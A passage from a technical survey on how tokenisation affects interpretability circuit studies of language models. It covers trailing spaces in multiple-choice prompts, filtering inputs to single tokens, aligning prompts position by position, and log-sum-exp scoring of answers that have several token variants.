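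Accuracy fell by 61 to 96 points across all the models and kinds of text. If the logarithms are natural, the probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 1,900 in the worst case and about 10 for Gemma on code. Larger models did no better than smaller ones and were sometimes worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more thoroughly how the tokeniser usually splits text, and so treat an unusual split as stronger evidence against the obvious continuation.

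Sampling methods can repair the problem. *Token healing* removes the last token of the prompt and allows only continuations that begin with the removed text. For Qwen3-32B, it raised accuracy to 99% in Chinese, 94% in code and 83% in German. *ByteSampler*, which considers every token sequence that could cover the end of the prompt, reached 100% in all three. These methods are less useful in circuit studies, which measure logits at a fixed position. Token healing would remove the space from "Answer: " and require the next token to start with one. The experimenter can get the same effect by ending the prompt with "Answer:" and measuring the logit of " D".

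In English, prompts that end on a whole word without a trailing space generally avoid the problem. A prompt that ends on an open bracket may not, because tokenisers often merge punctuation with its neighbours. In most of the tokenisers that Xu and colleagues tested, more than half of the punctuation marks in code ended inside a longer token. If a tokeniser produced " (D" as one token, " (" would be a partial token, but GPT-2's splitting pattern prevents this merge.

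GPT-4's pattern lets a bracket join the letter after it, which can cause a different problem. At the start of a line, "(D" may become a single token, but in " (D" the space joins the bracket and the letter is a separate token. The prompt can then safely end with "Answer: (", but the "D" that follows won't match the "(D" token in the option list. Putting a space before the bracket in each option restores the match. Chinchilla's tokeniser had a similar problem with numbers. It made "(1)" one token, so Lieberum and colleagues needed a different label format and prompt ending for numbered options.

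### Scoring the letter with and without its space

*Mind the Gap* measures how a trailing space affects multiple-choice answers, using 15 models on MMLU without worked examples. The researchers either ended the prompt with "Answer: " and scored the bare letters, or ended it with "Answer:" and scored the letters with a leading space. In both cases the options had the form "D. Oxide", so only the bare letters matched the option list.

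All 15 models were more accurate with the leading-space letters, and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.47% to 63.93%. Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 81.93% to 83.24%, overtaking Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which rose only from 82.31% to 82.60%. The effect was sometimes much larger on other benchmarks. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the study reports a gain of 11.7 points on HellaSwag, which tests whether models can choose the most likely continuation of a text, and a rise from 63.3% to 75.0% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

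The models' confidence usually matched their accuracy more closely too. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between the two shrank from 2.58 to 0.50 percentage points.

It may be surprising that the token missing from the option list did better. One explanation is that matching the list helps little and the trailing space does harm. *Mind the Gap* includes a variation that helps to separate the two. The researchers put a space before each label in the option list, so that the list contained " D" instead of "D", and tested Llama 3.1 8B again. Combining this with the original result gives four cases:

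| Labels in the option list | Prompt ends with "Answer: ", bare letter scored | Prompt ends with "Answer:", leading-space letter scored |
|---|---|---|
| "D" | 61.47% (match) | 63.93% (no match) |
| " D" | 61.89% (no match) | 63.25% (match) |

Removing the trailing space raised accuracy with both kinds of list, by 1.9 points on average. The matching cases were on average 0.6 points less accurate than the others. Matching the list therefore did not improve accuracy in this model, as expected if the trailing space was the cause. However, this is only one model and one benchmark, and changing the list alters more of the prompt than whether it matches.

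The loss of two or three points is small next to the losses of more than 60 points that Xu and colleagues found, but the two studies score answers differently. In the repetition task, the right token competes with the whole vocabulary. *Mind the Gap* compares only the four answer letters, so a trailing space lowers accuracy only if it affects some letters' logits more than others. The combined probability of the four letters could fall by much more than accuracy does.

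With numbered options, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% under both conventions. Its tokeniser splits " 1" into two tokens, the space and the digit, so the model receives the same input either way. The equal scores are therefore not separate evidence that trailing spaces cause the harm elsewhere.

The study also tried options labelled "(A)" to "(D)", which scored 62.07% with the trailing space and 64.18% without it. The appendix shows that the prompt still ended with "Answer: " or "Answer:" and that the bracket was part of the answer, which was "(X)" or " (X)" respectively, where X is the letter. The scores must come from a token that includes the letter, because a token containing only the bracket would be the same for all four options and could not give 64%. The comparison therefore tests the effect of the space before the bracket. It doesn't test Chinchilla's format, in which the prompt itself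 ends with "(".

The poor results for bare letters in *Mind the Gap* therefore don't count against Chinchilla's ending. Those letters followed a separate space token, which rarely comes before a letter in ordinary text. In "Answer: (D", the tokeniser would normally produce a bare letter.

### Choosing an ending

The alternative to the bracket is to keep "Answer:" and change the option list. In *OLMES*, a standard for making language model evaluations comparable, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) put a space before every label, so that each option starts with " A.", " B." and so on. The answer after "Answer:" is then the same token as the label, and the prompt has no trailing space. They chose this format to work with all current tokenisers, and developed the standard on 15 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table compares the options for the silicon question.

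| Last option | End of prompt | Scored token | Same token in the list? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(D) Oxide" | "Answer: (" | "D" | Yes, if the tokeniser separates bracket and letter | Covers only answers that open with a bracket |
| "D. Oxide" | "Answer:" | " D" | No | A component has to convert "D" into " D" |
| " D. Oxide" | "Answer:" | " D" | Yes | The model may still start with a word or a bracket |
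| "D. Oxide" | "Answer: " | "D" | Yes | The space is a partial token |

Worked examples can accompany any of these. Each shows the model a question with its answer in the required form, which makes other forms less likely. Gu and colleagues use five per task and choose them by hand so that the right answers are spread over the labels. A set with four As and one B might bias the model towards A. The examples need the same spacing and punctuation as the final question, because the model picks up whatever form they use.

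The choice of ending still matters when the prompt includes examples. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B with five examples scored 63.90% with the trailing space and 65.78% without it, even though the examples used the same tokenisation as the final answer. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the difference shrank to half a point and was no longer significant.

Worked examples also complicate a circuit study. Five questions with four options each add 20 labels and five answers to the prompt. A head that attends to "D" might be attending to one in an earlier example, and the experimenter has many more positions to patch and align. The Chinchilla circuit analysis used no examples, so each label appears once in the option list.

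The sources do not compare "Answer: (" with "Answer:" on the same model, so the choice between them rests on reasoning about tokens. For tracing heads that copy labels, the open bracket is the better starting point if the tokeniser keeps the letter separate in both the list and the ending. It excludes the leading-space variants, and the copied token is the same as the measured token. If the bracket and the letter merge, the *OLMES* format avoids the merge and still keeps those tokens the same. Worked examples are worth adding if the letters still receive too little of the total probability. A study that only needs accuracy has less reason to match tokens, given the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Any advantage of a trailing space before the letter is also available from another ending.

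### What a fixed ending leaves out

One objection to the bracket is that it supplies part of the answer. Without it, the model might have followed "Answer:" with " D", "The" or " Oxide". A circuit found after the bracket explains which letter comes next, but not why the model would answer with a letter.

How much this matters depends on how likely the bracket was. The probability that the model opens a bracket after "Answer:" and then writes D is

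P("(D") = P("(" after "Answer:") × P("D" after "Answer: (").

Suppose the model gives " (" a probability of 0.10 at the colon, and gives "D" a probability of 0.90 once the bracket is in the prompt. An experimenter who ends the prompt with the bracket measures the 0.90, but without the bracket the model would produce "(D" only 9% of the time. If its other answers mostly began with " Oxide", the heads that copy labels might play little part in its usual behaviour. The experimenter can check for this by running the prompt once without the bracket and reading the probability of " (" at the colon.

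Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their attribution, which leaves out components that favour answer letters in general. They found several of these while exploring the model. They also say that their conclusions about what components do apply only to the exact distribution of prompts they tested.

The reply to the objection is that the researchers were asking how the model finds the right letter, not how it settles on a format. Every prompt steers the answer to some extent, and "Answer:" already invites a short one. Holding the format fixed separates the two questions, much as single-token names did in the earlier work on GPT-2. Patching shows that the heads found this way affect the model's answer. The researchers also found largely the same components on the synthetic task, so the result doesn't depend on the facts in the MMLU questions.

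The reply convincingly supports the claim that these heads help choose the letter after an opening bracket. Its support for a general claim about how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions is weaker, because the synthetic task changes the content of the questions but keeps the multiple-choice form. The general claim would need evidence that the same heads also raise " D" when the prompt ends with "Answer:", or "Oxide" when the model answers in words.

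## Choosing words, letters and numbers that split in the same way

A patch at a fixed position can hit the wrong word if the clean and corrupted prompts have different numbers of tokens. Most circuit researchers avoid this by using only words, letters and numbers that the tokeniser splits in the same way, but this also limits what their circuits apply to.

### What one extra token overwrites

In the task of Wang and colleagues, one of two named people gives something to the other. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) uses templates such as "Then, [A] and [B] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". The corrupted prompt replaces the second [B] with an unrelated third name, [C], so it no longer shows whether A or B should receive the object.

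Suppose that A is Mary, B is John and C is Anneke, and that the tokeniser splits "Anneke" into " An" and "neke". The two prompts are identical for the first ten tokens and then diverge:

| Position | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John | gave | a | drink | to | |
| Corrupted | An | neke | gave | a | drink | to |

Patching the clean value at position 12 into the corrupted run overwrites the value for "neke" with the value for "gave". The mismatch is worse at position 15. In the clean run, this position holds the final "to", where the model computes its answer, but in the corrupted run it holds "drink". The corrupted run's answer comes from position 16, which doesn't exist in the clean run. A map of patching effects by position would have the wrong word under every position from 12 onwards.

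Counting positions from the end would line up "gave a drink to", but one token of "Anneke" would still have no counterpart. Each later word would also be one position further from the start in the corrupted run, so GPT-2 would add a different position vector to it.

With a one-token name such as "Sarah", all 15 positions match. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 sentences of this kind from 43 templates and 166 first names. They checked that every name is one token in all their models by tokenising it after the words "I am". This tests the name with a leading space, so a template that opened with a name would need a separate check.

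### Three-letter acronyms in GPT-2

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, studied how GPT-2 small turns a phrase such as "The Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO". They needed each letter to have its own position, both in the words and in the acronym, so they set two conditions. Each word had to be two tokens, a capital letter with its leading space and the rest of the word, as in " C" and "ane" for "Cane". The acronym had to be three single-letter tokens. GPT-2 has single tokens for frequent strings such as "ABC", so both conditions removed most of the candidates:

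| Candidates | Number left |
|---|---|
| Frequently used English nouns | 6,775 |
| Nouns that split into a capital letter and one more token | 381 |
| All three-letter combinations | 17,576 |
| Combinations that split into three letters | 2,740 |
| Combinations without Q, U or X, which begin few common nouns | 1,154 |

The paper then describes drawing from "152 possible acronyms" without explaining why the number is smaller, so it is unclear how many combinations were available for the final 800 prompts.

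Rare strings are much more likely to stay in three pieces. Of the 5,409 combinations that contain Q, U or X, 29% do, compared with 9% of the others. The resulting prompts are odd phrases like "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which GPT-2 should continue with "WVZ". García-Carrasco and colleagues wanted rare acronyms anyway, because GPT-2 might have memorised a common one such as "CPU".

The conditions also keep corrupted prompts aligned. To study the acronym's third letter in "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", the researchers replaced "Lender" with "Tandem", "Cane Knee" with "Ego Icy", or "CK" with "BJ". None of these replacements changes the number of tokens, so the researchers could follow the letter through the model by position. In the early layers, corrupting the word's initial lowered the logit difference by up to 5. From layer 8 on, the effect moved to the token just before the answer, which suggests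 that attention heads had carried the letter there.

The circuit consists of eight of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Four of them, the *letter mover heads*, attend from the position before each answer letter to the matching initial and copy it. The other four pass on information about the preceding words. When the researchers replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over the dataset, the model did as well as before.

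In the full model, the correct letter's logit was on average 2.22 higher than that of the strongest wrong capital letter, which makes the correct letter about nine times as probable. The paper equates this with a "probability difference" of about 90.2%, but that figure is the correct letter's share of the two letters' combined probability. The two letters' shares differ by about 80 percentage points.

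The letter mover heads also convert between variant tokens. The initial in the phrase is " C", with a leading space, and the answer is "C". The researchers used the heads' weights alone to calculate which letters the four heads together would promote when attending to each letter. Attending to a letter with a leading space promoted the same letter without one. Attending to a bare letter had no such clear effect. In this task, the copying heads therefore do the conversion themselves, and logit attribution can still find them when the prompt's tokens don't match the answer's.

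With a fixed layout, heads could succeed by attending to a fixed position without detecting an initial. When the researchers swapped the position vectors of the first and third initials, the letter mover heads' attention hardly changed. These heads do use position, but they get it mostly from how strongly earlier heads attend to the start-of-text token. That attention tends to weaken further into the prompt.

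The researchers also tried made-up words consisting of a capital-letter token and one to three random lower-case tokens. They report the same results but give no figures. This is good evidence that the circuit does not depend on the 381 nouns or on two-token words, but it covers only words whose initial is a separate token. If "Chief" is a single token, the heads have no "C" to attend to, and the circuit doesn't explain how the model would find the letter.

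### Years in GPT-2 and Llama 3

Numbers can split differently even when they have the same number of digits. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. GPT-2's tokeniser splits 1732 into "17" and "32", so the prompt ends where it would split most years of that century.

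Multiples of 100 and years in the 20th century are frequent enough that GPT-2's tokeniser keeps them as single tokens instead of splitting them after the second digit. GPT-2 could in principle predict "00" after "17", but that sequence never occurred in training, because 1700 is always one token. A low probability for "00" would therefore reflect the tokeniser rather than a comparison of years. Hanna and colleagues excluded all single-token years and took their start years from the 1100s to the 1700s. They also excluded the lowest and highest remaining year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer that is split into two tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) drops start years ending in 01 and 99 for the same reason.

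The corrupted prompts replace the last two digits of the start year with "01", which keeps the tokens aligned. A component that normally favours years above 32 then favours years above 01. The measure adds up the probabilities of all two-digit endings y, where YY is the ending of the start year:

probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > YY, minus Σ p(y) for y ≤ YY.

Unlike a logit difference, the probability difference falls if the model puts much of its probability on something other than a two-digit ending. GPT-2 averaged 81.7%. The circuit consists of seven attention heads, which bring the start year's ending to the final position, and the MLPs of the last four layers, which favour later years. When everything outside the circuit received corrupted inputs, the probability difference was still 72.7%, or 89% of the original. When only the circuit received them, it fell to −36.6%.

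In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) tested two models on the same task. GPT-2 small scored 100% and Llama-3-8B, a far larger model, scored 0.0%. The tokeniser is almost certainly the reason. *IGC* (2025), which adds a calculator to Llama 3.1 8B, reports that the model's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, so a four-digit year becomes a three-digit token followed by a one-digit token.

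| | GPT-2 small | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1741 | "17", "41" | "174", "1" |
| 1745 | "17", "45" | "174", "5" |
| End of the prompt | "17" | "17" |
| Next token needed for 1745 | "45" | "45", which never follows "17" in a normally split year |

For Llama, "17" is a partial token, like the cut-off words that Xu and colleagues tested. Haklay and colleagues found that the model wrote whitespace and gave the true answer a low probability. The score of 0.0% therefore does not show whether Llama can tell which year is later.

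Checking that the prompts align would not have revealed the problem, because every year in the dataset also takes two tokens in Llama. An experimenter could fit the prompt to the tokeniser by ending it with "174" and looking for a final digit above 1, but the prompt would then include the decade, and the model would only have to compare single digits.

Other models newer than GPT-2 can do the original task. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B each scored 99.6%. The study looks for heads that attend from position 11 to position 7. If years are split into two-digit tokens, these positions, counted from zero, hold the final "17" and the "32" of the start year. These models therefore probably split years as GPT-2 does.

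### Arithmetic in models that split numbers differently

Researchers who study arithmetic often avoid uneven splitting by choosing a suitable model. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) used three Llama models because their tokenisers have one token for every integer from 0 to 999. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) limited sums to between 200 and 999 and ended its prompts with "= ", including the space, so that the whole answer was the next token. The trailing space is safe here because Llama 3 treats the space before a number as a separate token.

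*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) studied arithmetic only in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the grounds that GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B lack single tokens for most two- and three-digit numbers. This is doubtful for two-digit numbers in GPT-2, since the greater-than measure relies on a token for each two-digit ending.

The same choice affects the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. Its circuit results cover four models on the names task but only Llama 3.1 8B on arithmetic. The researchers left out Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 because those models give each digit its own token. GPT-2 small is missing too, presumably because it got none of the additions and only 10% of the subtractions right. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a method that finds arithmetic circuits well in Llama would also do so in a model that gives each digit its own token.

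Gemma 2 does appear in another part of the benchmark, which tests whether a method can find where a model stores the "carry the one" step of an addition. One method learns which directions in the residual stream hold the carry. Interventions using this method had the predicted effect in up to 65% of cases in Llama and 35% in Gemma. The cause of this gap is unclear, because the models split numbers differently and Llama also adds more accurately (96% correct against Gemma's 65%).

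The choice of model matters because a model writes one token at a time, so the way it splits numbers affects how much of the answer it has to work out at once, as well as how it sees the numbers in the prompt. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) gives the example 147 + 255. Llama 3 has to produce "402" in a single step, while Mistral and Gemma first produce "4". An experimenter who measures the first answer token therefore measures the whole sum in Llama 3 but only the hundreds digit in Mistral and Gemma.

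Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, separated the effects of input and output tokenisation. They trained small transformers from scratch on three-digit addition, with either single digits or whole numbers as tokens on each side of the equals sign. Numbers were written units first, so that no digit depended on a carry from a later one. They then trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers, to predict each digit of the answer from the residual stream at the equals sign. The table shows the five most accurate versions of each model.

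| Input tokens | Output tokens | Correct answers | Digits that probes could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | First only |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | First only |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | All three |
| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | All three, the units less clearly |

The information that the probes could decode depended on the output tokens, not the input tokens. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output tokens also drive performance, and their training curves support this. Their accuracy figures fit this conclusion less well, because the model with digit inputs and whole-number outputs scored much closer to the two digit-output models than to the model with whole numbers on both sides.

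The contrast is weaker when language models write the most significant digit first, as they normally do. A carry from the tens can change the hundreds digit, so even a model that writes single digits has to account for digits it hasn't written yet. When Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in the usual order, probe accuracy for the second digit rose from 11% to 29% with digit inputs and from 12% to 69% with whole-number inputs.

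There is some evidence of a similar difference in large models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate pathways for units, tens and hundreds in models with multi-digit tokens, but only one pathway in models with single-digit tokens. In Llama 3 8B, nearly two thirds of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers were specific to one digit position. These models use the same tokeniser for input and output, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of input tokenisation from that of output tokenisation.

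Llama 3 splits numbers differently from Gemma and Mistral, so an addition circuit found in Llama 3 is weak evidence about how the other two add. Papers should therefore state how their models split numbers. Baeumel and colleagues checked 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned it. Another 83 compared models that split numbers differently without mentioning the difference.

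### Grouping tokens into labelled spans

Aligned prompts are easy to generate from one template but rare in ordinary text. Even the names task uses 15 templates of different lengths. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the prompts at five roles, each one token long, that all the templates share, such as the second mention of the giver and the last token. They had to pick out these roles by hand.

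Automatic methods usually ignore position. They score each *edge*, a connection between two components, at every position and add up the scores. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another then appears to do nothing. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues measured the effect of cancellation between positions on the names task in GPT-2 small. When they ranked the edges with and without cancellation, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed. Rankings from different samples of the data differed by only 3.9%.

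Their method scores each edge separately at each position. It avoids running a separate patch for every edge by using an approximation:

g(e) ≈ (z* − z) · ∇M,

where z is the sending component's output on the clean prompt, z* is its output on the corrupted prompt, and ∇M is how sensitively the measured quantity M, such as the logit difference, responds to a change in the receiving component's input. Attention also connects different positions, so the method adds separate scores for the query, key and value of each such connection.

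To combine examples of different lengths, the researchers use a *schema*, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every example. In a greater-than sentence, "war" and "Black Plague" could both fill a span labelled "Subject", although one has more tokens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score all edges in each example, token by token.
2. Within each example, add up the scores of all token-level edges that link the same components in the same two spans. Average these sums over the examples.
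3. Build the circuit backwards from the final logits, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit so far.
4. To test the circuit on an example, translate each span-level edge back into all its token-level edges, remove the effect of every other edge, and check whether the model still predicts the same token.

A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, can write the schema and assign tokens to its spans. It did this better when the researchers also marked the tokens that most influenced the studied model's output. Without these marks, Claude put all four digits of the start year in one span, but with them it separated the century from the last two digits, as the human schema did. The greater-than circuit depends on that separation because the heads attend only to the last two digits.

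The circuits that accounted for position matched the full model's predictions with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored it, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. Schemas from Claude with the marks did about as well as human ones. But the automatic procedure was not always reliable. The main results use the best of three runs for each setting, and in the worst run only 48.1% of examples had every token assigned to exactly one span in the right order. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B did not meet the researchers' threshold.

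Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order of spans is a limitation. Sentences that name the receiver first and sentences that name the giver first need separate datasets, unless one span covers both names and mixes their effects. Adding up scores within a span also allows opposite effects to cancel again, this time between tokens in the same phrase.

Schemas do not remove the need for aligned pairs either. They line up different examples, but the score still subtracts a clean value from a corrupted value at the same position, so "John" and "Anneke" would be as hard to compare as before. For a task about gender bias, the researchers avoided corrupted prompts by replacing values with averages over several examples. They also used only single-token names and 32 single-token professions. The unequal lengths in their data came from other phrases, such as "offered apples to", so their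 results don't yet show that the method works when the key words split differently.

### What filtering costs

The bias from filtering depends on the rule. Requiring single-token names favours common names. The acronym study's rule favours less common nouns, because GPT-2 encodes the most common ones as single tokens, and the greater-than task excludes the years that people write about most. Experimenters have to work out the direction of the bias for each rule and cannot assume that the remaining inputs are typical.

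Filtering leaves enough words to make large datasets, but it reduces the variety of words, which more sentences cannot restore. García-Carrasco and colleagues could have made far more than 800 prompts from the 381 nouns, and stopped there only to save computing time. Mueller and colleagues made 40,000 sentences from 166 names. The names that appear only in the benchmark's private test set are single tokens too. Adding a model can only shorten the list of names, because each name has to be a single token in every model.

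Many studies then keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, as *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* does. The resulting circuit describes how the model produces correct answers to inputs that were chosen because they split in the same way.

Patching results are hard to interpret without filtering. If a patch has no effect, the component may be irrelevant, or the patch may have been applied to the wrong word. Aligned inputs rule out the second explanation, and a reliable result for a narrow set of inputs is more useful than an ambiguous one for a wide set. This is a convincing reason to start with filtered inputs, but it doesn't justify extending the result to the inputs that the filter removed.

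The risk of that extension depends on the task. When a name is split, the model first has to join its pieces into one representation, but it could plausibly then copy the name with the same heads. The risk is greater for numbers, because the way a number splits changes what the model has to compute at each step. For example, Hanna and colleagues' circuit compares the last two digits of years that GPT-2 splits in the middle. This doesn't establish whether GPT-2 uses the same components to compare 1914 with 1939, which are each a single token.

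## Scoring an answer that stays on several tokens

An answer can be spread across several tokens even when the prompt ending is chosen carefully. This happened in the Chinchilla study when Lieberum and colleagues replaced the labels A to D with the numbers 1 to 4, so they added up the probabilities of five forms of each number.

### Chinchilla with numbered options

The researchers wanted to know whether the "correct letter" heads look for "the Nth item in a list" or for the particular letters A to D. In one test, they replaced the letters with numbers. Since "(1)" would have been a single token, they wrote the labels as "1:" to "4:" and replaced the ending "Answer: (" with "The correct number is number". Chinchilla then put significant probability on several forms of each answer, so the score for option 1 was the total for "1", "1.", "1:", "1," and "one".

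The paper calls this score the "total logprob", which has to mean the logarithm of the summed probabilities. With two forms at 0.20 and 0.30, the score is ln 0.50 = −0.69. Adding the two logarithms would instead give ln(0.20 × 0.30) = −2.81, but that product is not the probability that one form or the other appears. The sum also requires "1:" to be a single token, since otherwise the probability of "1" would already include the cases where the model writes "1:".

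Chinchilla did badly on the numbered questions, and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. An informal check suggested that these heads barely attended to the number labels, although the information stored there looked intact. The score covered five forms of the answer, so the model is unlikely to have scored badly just because it gave the right answer as "1." or "one". But the label format and the prompt ending also changed, so we can't conclude from this experiment that the numbers themselves caused the failure.

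### A logit difference for sets of tokens

Circuit studies need a version of this sum that works like a logit difference. For an answer a, define

L(a) = ln Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over every variant token v of a.

This function is called log-sum-exp. Softmax divides each exp(z(v)) by the same total Z, so L(a) = ln P(a) + ln Z. Subtracting the same expression for answer b removes Z:

M = L(a) − L(b) = ln P(a) − ln P(b).

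If each answer has only one variant, M is the ordinary logit difference. In the earlier constructed example, " A" has a probability of 0.20, "A" has 0.30, " B" has 0.27 and "B" has 0.03, so M = ln(0.50/0.30) = 0.51.

The gradient of M shows how much each logit matters. The derivative of ln S is the derivative of S divided by S, and only one term of the sum in L(a) contains z(v). Therefore

∂L(a)/∂z(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)) = p(v) / P(a), with the sum running over the variants u of a.

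Each variant's weight is its share of the answer's probability. For A, the weights are 0.20/0.50 = 0.4 for " A" and 0.30/0.50 = 0.6 for "A". For B, they are −0.9 and −0.1, because M subtracts L(b). All other tokens have a weight of zero.

These weights extend direct logit attribution to a set of tokens. If a component adds Δ(v) to the logit of each token v, its contribution to M is approximately

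Σ w(v) Δ(v) over the variants of a, minus Σ w(u) Δ(u) over the variants of b.

The experimenter takes a weighted average of the unembedding rows for each answer's variants and subtracts one answer's average from the other's. A component's contribution is the dot product of its output with this difference, divided by the usual normalising factor.

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to " A", 0.2 to "A", 0.3 to " B" and nothing to "B". Its contribution to A is 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and its contribution to B is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Its contribution to M is therefore 0.52 − 0.27 = 0.25. Using only the leading-space tokens would give 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

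A head that adds 1.0 to both leading-space tokens and nothing to the bare ones contributes 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 to M. This favours B, although the head affects only the spacing. The experimenter can detect this by also computing the difference within each spacing, " A" against " B" and "A" against "B", since both differences are zero for this head.

The attribution is approximate because the weights change as the logits change. For the spacing head, adding 1.0 to both logits changes M by exactly −0.41, while the approximation gives −0.5. If the head added ln 10 = 2.30 instead, the exact change would be −0.68 and the approximation would give −1.15. Recomputing M with and without each component's direct output gives exact values, but these no longer add up to a total across components.

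Even the approximate contributions don't add up to M, because L(a) is the weighted average of the variants' logits plus the entropy of the weights, −Σ w(v) ln w(v). The entropy is 0.673 for A and 0.325 for B. All the contributions, including that of the initial token vector, therefore add up to 0.16. The remaining 0.35 of M is the difference between the two entropies, which depend on how each answer spreads over its variants. A claim that certain heads explain 80% of the total should use 0.16 as the total.

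Patching needs no approximation, since the experimenter can calculate M from the logits of each run. M can also replace the logit difference in gradient-based methods such as the edge scores of Haklay and colleagues. The weights usually differ between clean and corrupted prompts, so a paper should state which run they come from.

### What the sum leaves out

A sum over single tokens misses any answer that begins with a separate space. After "Answer:", a model might write a bare space and then "D", and the space token looks the same for all four answers. Its contribution to D is

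P(" " after "Answer:") × P("D" after "Answer: ").

The second factor, the probability of D after a space token, requires another run with that token added to the prompt. If the space has probability 0.10 and D then has probability 0.90, the experimenter adds their product, 0.09, to the total for D. The same extra run gives the second factor for all four letters. Llama 3 treats the space before a number as a separate token, so for numbered options the two-token sequence may account for most of the probability.

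The extra run complicates patching. A component at the colon may affect whether the model writes a space, while components at the space can affect which letter follows. The experimenter has to decide whether to patch one position or both, and has to apply the same patch at the colon in both runs.

The token " A" has the opposite problem, because it may be the article at the start of a sentence. Another run with " A" added to the prompt gives the probability that the answer ends there, which is Ansari's stop factor. If that probability is 0.70, only 0.14 of the 0.20 on " A" counts towards the label, and M falls from 0.51 to ln(0.44/0.30) = 0.38. This assumes that the bare "A" and both forms of "B" are always labels, so it is safer to apply the same check to every variant.

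The experimenter also has to fix the list of variants before seeing the patching results. In the constructed example, B is ahead on the leading-space tokens and A is ahead on the bare tokens, so someone who chose between them afterwards could report either answer as the winner. Choosing the variants still requires looking at the most likely next tokens, and the Chinchilla list reflects where the model put its probability. The experimenter can do this on a separate set of prompts, then apply one rule to all answers, such as "the label with or without a leading space, full stop or comma".

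### Choosing what to compare the answer with

A common alternative to computing softmax over the whole vocabulary is to restrict it to the labels. This leaves the ratio between two labels' probabilities unchanged, but hides any probability on other tokens. For example, in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and counted an answer as correct if its label was the most probable of the four. Their answer tokens include a leading space for some of the tokenisers.

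When Lieberum and colleagues patched all 45 Chinchilla components, they reported two scores. Accuracy depended only on which of the four letters ranked highest, while the loss used softmax over the full vocabulary. If a patch halved the probability of every letter, accuracy would stay the same but the loss would rise by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Reporting both therefore shows whether a patch has made the model less likely to answer with a letter at all, as well as whether it has damaged the choice of letter.

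Tokens outside the label set can also reveal part of the mechanism. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* includes prompts with the labels Q, Z, R and X. It tracks how the prediction develops with *vocabulary projection*, which multiplies the residual stream after each layer by the unembedding matrix as if that layer were the last. On these prompts, the Olmo and Qwen models sometimes gave high logits to A, B, C and D at first, and switched to the labels in the prompt only in later layers. A score restricted to Q, Z, R and X would not have shown the early high logits for A, B, C and D. The paper also plots the highest score of any token outside the labels.

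They used both logits and probabilities because each shows something the other doesn't. Logits show when a component pushes a wrong answer's logit well below average, while that answer's probability may be near zero with or without the component. Contributions from different components also add up in logits. Probabilities show whether an answer is competitive with the rest of the vocabulary, allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales, and distinguish a rise in the answer's logit from a rise in all logits together.

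Direct logit attribution to a single answer needs a baseline for the same reason. The average over the four answer letters, which was used for Chinchilla, misses components that raise the logits of all four letters together. An average over the whole vocabulary captures these components, but it also captures ones that only lower the logits of other tokens. Lieberum and colleagues write that this second kind decreases the probability of the correct letter, but lowering other tokens' logits would increase it.

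Neither average takes account of how likely the other tokens are. The gradient of a token's log probability does, and gives the contribution

Δ(t) − Σ p(u) Δ(u), with the sum running over every token u in the vocabulary.

Suppose "D" has a probability of 0.50 and "The" has 0.30, and a component adds 0.2 to both logits and nothing to any other. With the four-letter average as the baseline, the component contributes 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 to "D". With the average over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it contributes almost exactly 0.2. With the probability-weighted baseline, it contributes only 0.2 − (0.10 + 0.06) = 0.04, because it raises the logit of "The", the main competitor, by the same amount. The probability-weighted baseline is useful for explaining why the model writes "D" at all, while the four-letter average is better suited to explaining why it writes "D" and not "B".

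### Labels and options of several tokens

For an answer with tokens t₁ to tₙ, the model's probability is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

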